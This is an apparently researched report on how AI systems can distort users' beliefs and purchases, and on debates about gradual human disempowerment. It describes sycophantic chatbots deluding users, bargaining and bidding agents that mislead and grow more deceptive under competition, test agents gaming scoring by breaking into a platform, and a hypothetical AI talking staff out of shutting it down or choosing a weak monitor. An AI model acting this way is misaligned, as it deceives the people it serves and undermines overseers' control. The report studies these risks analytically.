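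4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial. A reassuring headline multiplies her odds that vaccines are safe by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5), and an alarming one divides them by 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues counted a simulated user as deluded if she became at least 99% sure of a falsehood within 100 rounds. If she starts at even odds, this takes 12 more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, because each extra alarming headline multiplies the odds by 1.5 and they must reach 99 to 1. With an impartial chatbot, her chance of becoming deluded is at most (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. With a chatbot that always flattered and could invent headlines, half of the simulated users became deluded. Such a chatbot only echoes the user, so the facts have no influence on what she ends up believing.

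Restricting the flattering chatbot to true headlines reduced the rate of delusion, but the rate stayed well above that with an impartial chatbot. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the flattering chatbot can report an alarming headline if at least one of the two available headlines is alarming, which happens 64% of the time (1 − (3/5)²). An impartial chatbot would report one only 40% of the time. When the user says that vaccines are safe, the flattering chatbot reports an alarming headline only if both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time.

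While she is undecided, the 64% and 16% average out to 40%, the same share of alarming headlines she would hear from an impartial chatbot. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the danger, most of the headlines she hears are alarming, and they move her further from the truth even though each one is true. With these numbers, a chatbot that always flatters but never lies would delude at most about 15% of users.

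Knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic only partly protects users. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew this and tried to work out how often the chatbot was flattering them. These users were deluded far less often, and they could detect a chatbot that flattered constantly. But a chatbot that flattered only some of the time still deluded more of them than an impartial one did. Sycophantic chatbots that chose which true facts to present misled these users more often than those that invented facts, because selection is harder to detect statistically than invention.

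*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment that tested three warning labels on people seeking advice about personal conflicts. The labels changed how people saw the AI, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

The model's main weakness is that its user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. A real person can ask a doctor, and a few independent sources could keep their confidence in a false claim from reaching 99%. Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist, but that holds only for people with no other source of information.

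Some heavy users come close to that situation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. The researchers selected all 19 logs because they showed signs of delusional thinking, so the study can't show how common such cases are or whether sycophancy caused them.

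### How far to trust the rates

The figure of 1 in 1,300 depends on the judgement of one model, Claude Opus 4.5. In a test, the model gave the same rating as a human reviewer 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. But the test used only 50 conversations and deliberately included many severe ones, so it can't measure how often the model raises a false alarm in ordinary traffic. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, about two thirds of its severe ratings would be false alarms. In a separate check, the first filter also wrongly threw out about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

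The rates also come from one company's users in one week, mostly talking to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. They aren't compared with what would have happened without the AI, and someone whose assistant agrees that her partner is selfish might have heard the same from her sister.

Other evidence from Claude.ai shows users in a more active role. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 and classed 72% as led by the user, with the AI assisting. Users took the assistant's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks, but only 13% of high-stakes ones. They substantially reworked it in over half of the high-stakes conversations.

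This is evidence that most people don't simply do what a chatbot tells them. It is weaker evidence that they judge its advice well, since someone can rewrite every sentence of a break-up message without questioning the chatbot's verdict on the relationship. Experiments on AI advice at work found that people often miss errors in the advice even when they are free to reject it.

The classifier had access only to the transcript, which is the most important limitation for assessing commercial manipulation. If a purchasing assistant mentioned Birch's one late delivery but left out Alder's five, the conversation would look sensible and well informed. Low rates of visible distortion therefore don't rule out extensive steering by omission.

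### Is this manipulation?

Anthropic says the users in Sharma's study "are not being passively manipulated". They asked for verdicts and scripts, usually accepted them with little resistance, and, in the company's view, gave up their judgement voluntarily. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) partly supports this view, noting that users control the prompts and the course of the conversation, while the model's agreement comes from statistical tendencies.

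*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users disagree about why ChatGPT flatters them. Some see the flattery as manipulation or as a business decision to keep them subscribed. Others see it as a by-product of training, or blame users for rewarding it.

The objection to Anthropic's position is that asking for advice is different from asking for agreement. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" usually wants to know, and can't allow for a bias towards "no" that she isn't aware of. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) likens such unrecognised influence to dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick people into choices. On Klenk's account, an answer is manipulative if it serves to win approval regardless of the reasons for or against it, no matter who started the conversation. Carroll and colleagues would also want evidence that the system's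 behaviour resembles planning, which a habit of agreeing may not provide.

Anthropic's argument is much more convincing for actions than for beliefs. A person who requests a script knows she is getting one, but when beliefs are at stake, people expect an honest answer and often never find out that they didn't get one.

Flattery also pushes users in different directions, whereas an assistant working for a sponsor would push them all the same way. In the vaccine model, the chatbot that always flatters leaves some users certain of the truth and others certain of the opposite, depending on which way they first leaned.

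## What happens when AI agents buy, sell and negotiate for people?

A user who asks an assistant for advice still sees the answer and makes the choice. In agentic commerce, an agent searches for products, compares them and often pays, so the user may see only the product that arrives. Alibaba's Qwen chatbot, for example, already lets people order food and drink without leaving the app.

When a shopper lets an AI agent choose for her, sellers have to influence the agent instead. She may fall for a warm description or a countdown timer. The agent may not, but its choice can depend on other things that don't matter to her, such as where a product sits on a page. She can't notice that bias because she never sees the page. She can judge only the result, and a decent product at a tolerable price looks the same to her whether or not a better offer existed.

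### One purchase from request to payment

Suppose the office manager tells her firm's agent to order a year's supply of paper and lets it pay. The purchase has six steps, and someone could tilt it at each one:

1. The agent asks what she needs. Its operator could have it ask about delivery speed, where Alder is strong, and never about price.
2. The agent picks services to search. The operator or the model's maker could favour a marketplace that pays for the traffic, so suppliers elsewhere never come up.
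3. Each service returns a list of offers. The marketplace could put Alder first or give it a badge, the service could insert an advertisement, and Alder could word its listing to appeal to agents.
4. The agent compares the offers. Its training may have left it with biases, and the operator's hidden instructions can add more.
5. The agent haggles with Alder's sales agent, which may mislead it about the lowest price Alder would accept.
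6. The agent pays and reports back. The operator could collect a commission, and the report could leave out that Birch was cheaper.

The first step, asking shoppers about their preferences, looks the most innocent. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested it on simulated shoppers choosing between two products. In one example, a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. Pair B is far more comfortable, but pair A is cheaper and much better on a third quality, which she values most. Asked whether comfort or battery life matters more, she truthfully answers comfort, and the recommender picks B, even though A is worth more to her (0.76 versus 0.53 on Li's scale).

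The recommender didn't know which product had a sponsor, so inspecting the ranking step would have found nothing wrong. Across 40 test cases, one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored recommendations from 40% to 70%. Twelve choices became worse for the shopper and none became better. But Li had explicitly told the model to leave out the rival's strength. When Li told the model only that the platform would benefit from one product, and asked it to stay helpful, no recommendation changed.

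Sellers can also use the shopper's answers against her. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue that what she tells an agent about herself can reveal to sellers how much she is willing to pay.

The second step may be the hardest for a user to see. Qiu and Mei regard an agent's choice of which service to consult as a more powerful and less visible version of the suggested links on a search page.

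At the third step, the data themselves may be false. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed 23-turn investment conversations with eight models, once with clean market data and once with manipulated data. It reports that with the manipulated data, the agents' recommendations did not match the user's stated risk tolerance in 65–99% of turns. Standard quality scores barely changed, because they measure whether a stock is relevant, not whether it is too risky for the user. A firm that relied on these scores to monitor its agent would not have noticed the problem.

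### What sways a buying agent

The best evidence on the third and fourth steps comes from Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock online shop and had three models of that year choose products in it, nearly 4,000 times each. They shuffled the products' positions and assigned badges at random, so differences in quality can't explain the effects. They then fitted a standard formula for choices:

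P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the score for product i, the sum of the weights of its features. A badge with weight b multiplies the odds that the agent picks the product by eᵇ. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge had a weight of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. The table shows how three changes would affect a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

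| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The same formula gives the badge's value in money. Claude's weight on the logarithm of price was −1.62, so the badge would offset a price exp(1.06/1.62) = 1.92 times as high. A seller that gained the badge could therefore charge 92% more, and Claude would be just as likely to choose its product. The equivalent increase was 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini. Because the platform awards the badge, it can strongly influence agents' choices without changing the product or the price.

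A product's position on the page also had a large effect on what the agents chose. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position or replacing the web page with a plain text list did little to help. Models also favoured different positions. In the text list, Claude and GPT-4.1 preferred the first product, while Gemini preferred the third.

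Sellers can respond by rewording their listings. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite the description of one product out of eight, with instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but a few had very large ones, including a gain of 23.6 points for a phone cover. Some rewrites may have told the agent something useful, but the phone cover itself and its price had not changed.

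People have biases of this kind too, and the experiment included no human shoppers for comparison. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that agents' biases are easier to exploit because they are uniform. A platform adjusting its rankings and a seller adjusting its listings can each learn by trial and error what works on a widely used model, without any agreement between them. The paper also cites the Magentic Marketplace study, in which agents favoured the first offer so heavily that answering quickly gave sellers a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than quality did. However, Allouah and colleagues found that model updates can drastically change market shares, so a seller's trick may suddenly stop working after an update.

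The role an operator assigns to an agent also affects its choices. *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, 2026), cited by Li, varied the party a shopping agent serves and found that the assigned role biased how the agent treated sponsored products. This fits the earlier result that flight-booking assistants often recommended the more expensive sponsored flight when they worked for the booking site. A buyer's own agent may therefore choose differently from one the shop provides, even if both run on the same model.

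### Advertising that only the agent reads

Many agents get information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. An agent sends a query to a server, such as one that searches for shoes. The server's reply, which can include advertising, is added to the text the model reads before it answers.

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured how common advertising is in tools for AI agents. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded without a login. They sent test queries to tools that only look things up, and had language models check suspicious results. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57%. Of these, 495 declared it in their descriptions, 226 returned ads in the tests, and some did both. Among 122,656 packages that people can run on their own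 computers, only 52 served ads.

Most of the ads that the researchers could classify were affiliate links, which earn the server's operator a commission if someone buys. The researchers found such links on 97 servers, and products promoted as sponsored on only nine. An operator can attach an affiliate link to a result that the server would have returned anyway, while a sponsored product can change what the agent sees and in what order. The researchers also identified 173 specialised advertising networks that target agents, but found their use mentioned on only ten servers.

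The user sees only what the model passes on. The study measured only what reached the agent, and that was often too little for an honest report. Of 6,499 ads, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42% had neither that label nor any of the four other kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. Even if a model repeated one of those undisclosed ads word for word, the user would not learn that someone had paid for it. About 65% of the links did not show where they led.

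A share as small as 0.57% counts against the idea that paid influence already pervades agents' tools. The figure probably understates the total, since the researchers couldn't test nearly 160,000 of the addresses, which required a login. The count also treats unused and busy servers the same, so it doesn't show how many purchases the ads affect.

### Bargaining agents that mislead from the start

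When an agent haggles for someone, the other side may have an agent too. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over goods such as rice and soap. Suppose a bag of rice is worth $2.00 to the buyer, and the seller could get $1.00 for it elsewhere. Any price in between benefits both, and $1.50 divides the $1.00 gain equally. In each of up to six rounds, both agents send a message and name a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price, they trade at the midpoint.

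The researchers varied which agents knew the other's limit and tested five models as their makers released them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They used GPT-5.2 to rate the informed agents' honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). When only one side was informed, average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. In one game, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 for its rice called $1.95 a "fair price". The uninformed agents leaned slightly towards trusting such claims.

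The models made these misleading claims before any training on profit, but the claims didn't get them better deals. With all five models, the agent that didn't know the other's limit got the better deal, contrary to what standard theory predicts. Uninformed buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 70% of the gain, equivalent to a price of $1.30 in the rice example. In about two thirds of games, uninformed agents opened with an offer beyond the other side's limit, which had the effect of a tough stance. Informed agents did worse because they knew a deal was possible and conceded more.

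Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with profit as its only reward. The trained seller raised prices by 35–47% of the gain at stake, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price exceeded what the product was worth to the buyer, so buyers lost money on average. A model trained as a buyer also got better prices, though its honesty score fell by only 0.35. When the same model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals and wasted up to 14% of the available gain.

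The training raised both profit and deception, but that doesn't prove that deception caused the higher profit. The trained seller's messages could be bland pleasantries while its price demands became extreme. The honesty ratings also depend on which model assigns them. The human check covered just 20 games, and one of the researchers did the judging.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

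Competition can change an agent without retraining. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bids, and an auditor, who compared the bids with the profiles. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

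The table averages the results of six models whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |

Most of the deception was therefore there at the start, and competition made it denser, as it did in the sales pitches studied in Moloch's Bargain. The threshold in the first row is low, since a session counts if it contains even one exaggerated skill.

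Ying and colleagues' results are less clear than their conclusion that deception wins. The share of bids won rose sixfold while the number of false claims rose by about a tenth, so the agents must have improved their bids in other ways. When the researchers steered the rewriting towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid, but its bids still contained more than five false claims per session by the auditor's count, so this doesn't show that honesty wins either. Strategies steered towards deception carried over better to new scenarios, but the researchers tried only nine. Unlike a real client, theirs never checked a reference or remembered a broken promise.

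Market selection can do harm even when no agent learns anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. Altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions, which never mentioned the market or its rules. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds when wrong answers cost money, but fell from 37% to 10% when only the length of the work did.

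Careful work takes more text, so selecting the cheapest agents removed it from the second market. This happened even though no agent there had a reason to answer badly or could have known that short answers were favored. A firm that keeps whichever purchasing agents cost least to run could end up with careless ones in the same way, unless it also checks what they buy.

### Two field trials with real goods

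In *Project Vend*, a test Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the agent lost money and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value. In a second phase with newer models and shops in three cities, Anthropic largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, but The Decoder says the agent remained open to manipulation.

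The first shop's failure was obvious because its accounts showed a loss. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a case where poor results are harder to see. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a $100 budget. Their agents then haggled in an online marketplace for a week without asking them to approve anything. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose trades the employees actually carried out.

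Anthropic secretly ran four versions of this market. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. The median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

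The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average ratings were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and saw both sets of results without knowing which model had produced which. Seventeen preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. With so few people, that split could reflect no awareness at all or a moderate tendency to spot the better result.

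Still, they could compare outcomes side by side, which ordinary users can't do. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 doesn't learn that another agent would have got $65. The participants also couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough, because aggressive instructions had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for sellers' asking prices.

Both agents were loyal, but Haiku bargained less well. A disloyal agent that gave up a few dollars on each deal would have produced the same kind of results. If people can't detect losses caused by weak bargaining, they're unlikely to detect similar losses caused by an agent earning a commission.

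### Could a loyal agent resist sales tactics?

There is a good case that agents could protect buyers. An agent doesn't get tired, so it can read the fiftieth offer as carefully as the first. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) puts part of this case in an economic model. When people compare products, whatever stands out can distort their choice. An agent that picks the best product for them removes this distortion because they no longer make the comparison themselves.

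Several experiments support this. In the mock shop, a tag announcing scarce stock made no clear difference to two models and put the third off. All three were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored, whereas such labels made little difference to people in the eBook shop. Other research that Qiu and Mei review found agents less responsive to visual and emotional advertising. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on real shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did. A low rank still made them more likely to overlook a product, but the effect was smaller than for people. Position affected their choices mainly at low reasoning effort, which suggests that the strong position bias in the mock shop isn't inevitable.

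Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* found that a high place on Amazon's search page doesn't secure a product a place in the answers of the assistant that already advises Amazon's shoppers. But Amazon owns the assistant, so its independence from the search ranking doesn't show that it serves the buyer's interests.

Emotional tactics can also work on AI agents. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had AI buyers haggle with AI sellers over 20 items from Craigslist listings, such as furniture and vehicles. Software tried many sequences drawn from seven emotions for the buyer to express, kept those that won the best prices and recombined them. The resulting buyers saved more than both buyers with no emotional instructions and buyers that stuck to one emotion. The sellers were ordinary commercial models such as GPT-5-mini, with no instructions to consider the buyer's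 feelings.

The evidence suggests that agents have different weaknesses from people, and that some are easy to reduce. More reasoning reduces position bias. In the mock shop, telling the agent to ignore position and put price first reduced the "Overall Pick" badge's effect on its choices, although some position bias remained. A buyer can give such instructions only if she controls the agent. The model in *Artificial Shoppers* also assumes that the agent knows what she wants and can buy from anyone. In that model, the platform earns commission only on products it hosts, which gives a real company in that position a reason to offer her a less independent agent.

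## Could many small steps add up to a lasting loss of human control?

An office that overpays slightly for paper because its agent earns a commission loses a little money, but it still runs its own affairs and can switch agents. Under gradual disempowerment, people would lose the power to make such corrections. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes how this might happen. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

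### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument starts from the premise that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials, soldiers and, in a democracy, voters. This gives people some influence even over leaders who don't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit alignment, an institution's tendency to serve people because it couldn't function without them.

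The next premise is that AI weakens this need. If agents do a firm's purchasing, a strike by purchasing clerks no longer stops it. If a government raises most of its money from automated companies, it depends less on its citizens' wages and so has less reason to keep them content. The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. AI may also worsen faults that institutions already have, for example by making a company better at chasing clicks in ways that harm its users.

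Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state then reinforce one another, even if nobody planned it. For example, the richest companies might employ few people and pay for campaigns against taxing automation. Voters who get most of their news and entertainment from AI might come to see handing decisions over to it as normal, and elect governments that automate more.

Finally, the loss may become irreversible. People without jobs can't strike, and people without money can't take their custom elsewhere.

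The evidence supports some of these premises better than others. The premise that institutions respond to the people they need is familiar from business and politics. How much AI weakens that need depends on how much work it takes over. Software developers are delegating more work to AI, but this is only a beginning. The most speculative premise is that the loss of control would be irreversible, because elections, courts, strikes, boycotts and ownership would all have to fail together.

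### Where manipulation comes in

A gradual loss of human control doesn't require deceit. Every firm could openly replace its clerks with honest AI to save money. Proof that AI systems never manipulate anyone therefore wouldn't refute the argument, and proof that they often do wouldn't show that people are about to lose control of society.

Manipulation could still speed up the loss of control. A purchase or a vote gives people control over an institution only if it reflects their own judgement, so manipulating these choices directly weakens explicit control. Unnoticed manipulation also hides the loss from people who might try to reverse it.

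Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. They argue that if an assistant distorts its user's judgement but the team still outperforms people working alone, important work will pass to teams whose output doesn't reflect human values. So far there is little sign of this. In their data, conversations about software, where such teams are most common, were among the least likely to distort anyone's judgement.

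### An illustration of how small effects combine

Suppose covert promotion moves 18 in 100 of the choices that people make with an assistant, which is about the gap between concealed persuasion and the ordinary search page in the eBook shop. Suppose also that a third of all purchases pass through assistants. Then

0.18 × 1/3 = 0.06,

so about 6 in 100 purchases change. This is an illustration and not a forecast. The 18 comes from a choice of one free book, the third is an assumption, and the sum treats every assistant as a covert promoter, for which there is no public evidence.

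Even so, the result is closer to a small extra expense than to a loss of control. If each changed purchase cost 6% more, as Alder's paper does, total spending would rise by 0.36%, or $3,600 for a firm that spends $1 million a year.

Several things would reduce the effect. The effects of different sponsors partly cancel out. If three equal suppliers each sponsor one of three equally popular assistants, each supplier gains 2 purchases in 100 through its own assistant and loses 2 through the other two, so market shares don't change. But six buyers in 100 still end up with something they wouldn't have chosen. Returns and bad reviews help when the product disappoints. Competition helps if a rival can offer an assistant that promotes nothing and customers can tell the difference.

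Other conditions would increase it. If all three assistants ran on one shared model with one sponsor, that supplier's share would rise from 33% to 39%. If only two companies sold assistants, a dissatisfied customer would have only one alternative, possibly with the same faults. If a firm used a second copy of a model to audit the first, the auditor might have the same tilt and approve the purchases.

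How far the changes accumulate depends on how much of the shift is corrected. Suppose promotion shifts one more purchase in 100 each year, while customers, rivals and regulators undo a fraction c of the total shift each year. The shift stops growing when the yearly correction equals the yearly addition, which happens at 1/c purchases in 100. It levels off at 4 in 100 if they undo a quarter of it each year, and at 50 in 100 if they undo only a fiftieth. Small yearly changes can therefore add up to a large one if almost nothing corrects them, which is why the no-correction premise matters.

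### Two routes to catastrophe

The first route, drift, doesn't require any AI system to have aims of its own. Assistants keep earning commissions, winning approval and cutting costs, and people gradually have less say. In the second route, power-seeking, a system acquires aims that its developers didn't intend and uses its influence over people to protect those aims. It might convince staff that shutting it down would be too risky, or recommend a weak system to check its work.

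To show drift, researchers would have to follow institutions for years and find that they came to rely less on people, that they served people worse as a result, and that attempts to reverse this failed. The existing evidence on delegation, sponsored recommendations and companion apps covers only the beginning of this sequence. Studies of single purchases and conversations can't show whether institutions later stop responding to people.

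Evidence of power-seeking would have to be different. It would have to show a system in ordinary use pursuing the same unintended aim across many tasks and influencing people in order to keep that aim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to such behaviour. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the right property, covered enough of it and applied outside the laboratory.

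Uuk and colleagues judged six of the properties "weakly plausible", including persuasion, self-preservation and strategic deception. The label describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence leaned against situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and was contradictory on whether models can copy themselves without help. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world. The researchers add that it may never be possible to test the most dangerous abilities both responsibly and realistically enough.

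Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and later events have been more dramatic. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The incident shows that agents can jointly pursue an aim nobody gave them, but these agents attacked computers and didn't try to persuade anyone.

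The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also found the evidence limited. It said that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread, and that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways.

There is more evidence for how drift would start, because it starts with products already on sale and incentives that companies already have. There is no direct evidence for how either route would end. Uuk and colleagues left out the "passive" loss of control that comes from delegating decisions, so their results can't show which route is more likely.

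### Would the owners stay in charge?

The most detailed reply to the paper is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by the researcher Tom Davidson. He accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the companies, and AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn something, governments can tax it at a rate above 50% and hand out the money.

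Davidson therefore expects a few people to gain extreme power, which he considers a real danger. He guesses that everybody losing power is ten times less likely, provided developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

Kulveit replied to Davidson's notes that property and taxes protect people only as long as a state enforces them. If people had no prospect of work and lived on investments and public payments, they would depend on the state far more than they do now, because they couldn't earn a wage if they lost their savings, as workers can today.

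Kulveit added that institutions can collect money in someone's name without giving them any say over it. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office. Centuries ago the king had a good deal of influence over customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but now he has hardly any influence over them. Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power.

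Davidson has the better argument on whether everyone would lose power. Kulveit shows how owners could lose real control of what they own, but not why the people who profit most would let that happen. But a society run by a few owners would also be a lasting loss of control for the many people who own little, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the owners would lose control too.

### Would customers punish harmful AI?

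Davidson also thinks that people with money will avoid AI that harms them. He accepts that products such as TikTok already exploit psychological weaknesses. But he argues that people who fall for such products visibly do badly, and that others copy those who cope better.

Some evidence supports him. Shoppers on the eBook search page hardly responded to promoted results, perhaps because they have learned to ignore advertising. Users who noticed pressure from companion apps were also more inclined to quit.

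Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what customers want, so AI that produces most of the culture would shape the preferences that are supposed to constrain it. He argued that money gives little protection against this, citing anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan that he says influence what Elon Musk thinks, despite Musk's vastly greater wealth. Davidson replied that people would own the AI that produced the culture.

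That reply doesn't help the audience much, since the owner of a news app may profit from giving readers a taste for gossip. Davidson's objection works for harms that customers can see, but people can't learn from each other's mistakes if nobody notices them. The habits that protected people on the search page didn't protect them from a persuasive assistant.

### Would honest AI sound the alarm?

Davidson argues that if alignment is solved, the leaders of states and companies will have truthful AI advisers far more intelligent than themselves. These advisers could warn them that current policies would cost them their power. Because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, he thinks their leaders could then agree to stop.

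Kulveit answers that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. He expects a government's systems to serve the government as an institution, in which case the people nominally in charge will just approve whatever the systems produce. Systems loyal to one person, such as a president, would bring a country closer to dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals.

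Davidson then tried to make the best case for the paper himself. In his scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them and their politics, so companies stop selling AI that tells the truth about awkward subjects and eventually believe their own marketing. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

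The experiments on sycophancy support one step in the scenario, people's preference for flattery, but Anthropic's progress in reducing sycophancy suggests that companies can supply more honest advisers when they try. Davidson's objection also assumes that leaders would act on a warning, but a company might believe its honest adviser and still keep automating because a rival would otherwise undercut it.

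### Would people resist?

Davidson suggests that people can deal with the problem as it emerges, because a gradual process gives them time to understand it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and argues that a smooth slide into disempowerment is implausible. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, and that they assume security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution.

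History suggests that people fight back against technology they see as a threat. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

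Jedlička is right that the paper treats people as too passive. The machine-breakers are a mixed precedent, though, since he notes that their direct impact was often short-lived. People also resist harms they can see. A job loss or a new data centre has obvious victims, while an office that pays 6% too much for paper may never find out. Resistance would probably be fierce if the main threat were mass unemployment, but unnoticed steering is the part of the process that resistance is least likely to stop.

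### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Most of these critics assume that losing control would be bad, but Davidson questions that. He thinks an aligned AI could be wiser and less selfish than people, and that refusing to hand decisions over to it might be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a less drastic version of the idea, in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AI. This is like a passenger choosing the destination without steering, but the comparison works only if she can tell where the car is going and can get out.

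AI company leaders argued about the same question in public in November 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised it at Harvard in October, when he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry consider this inevitable, though not necessarily good. On 18 November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his personal view.

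A week later, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

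Anthropic's rivals had already spoken out without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

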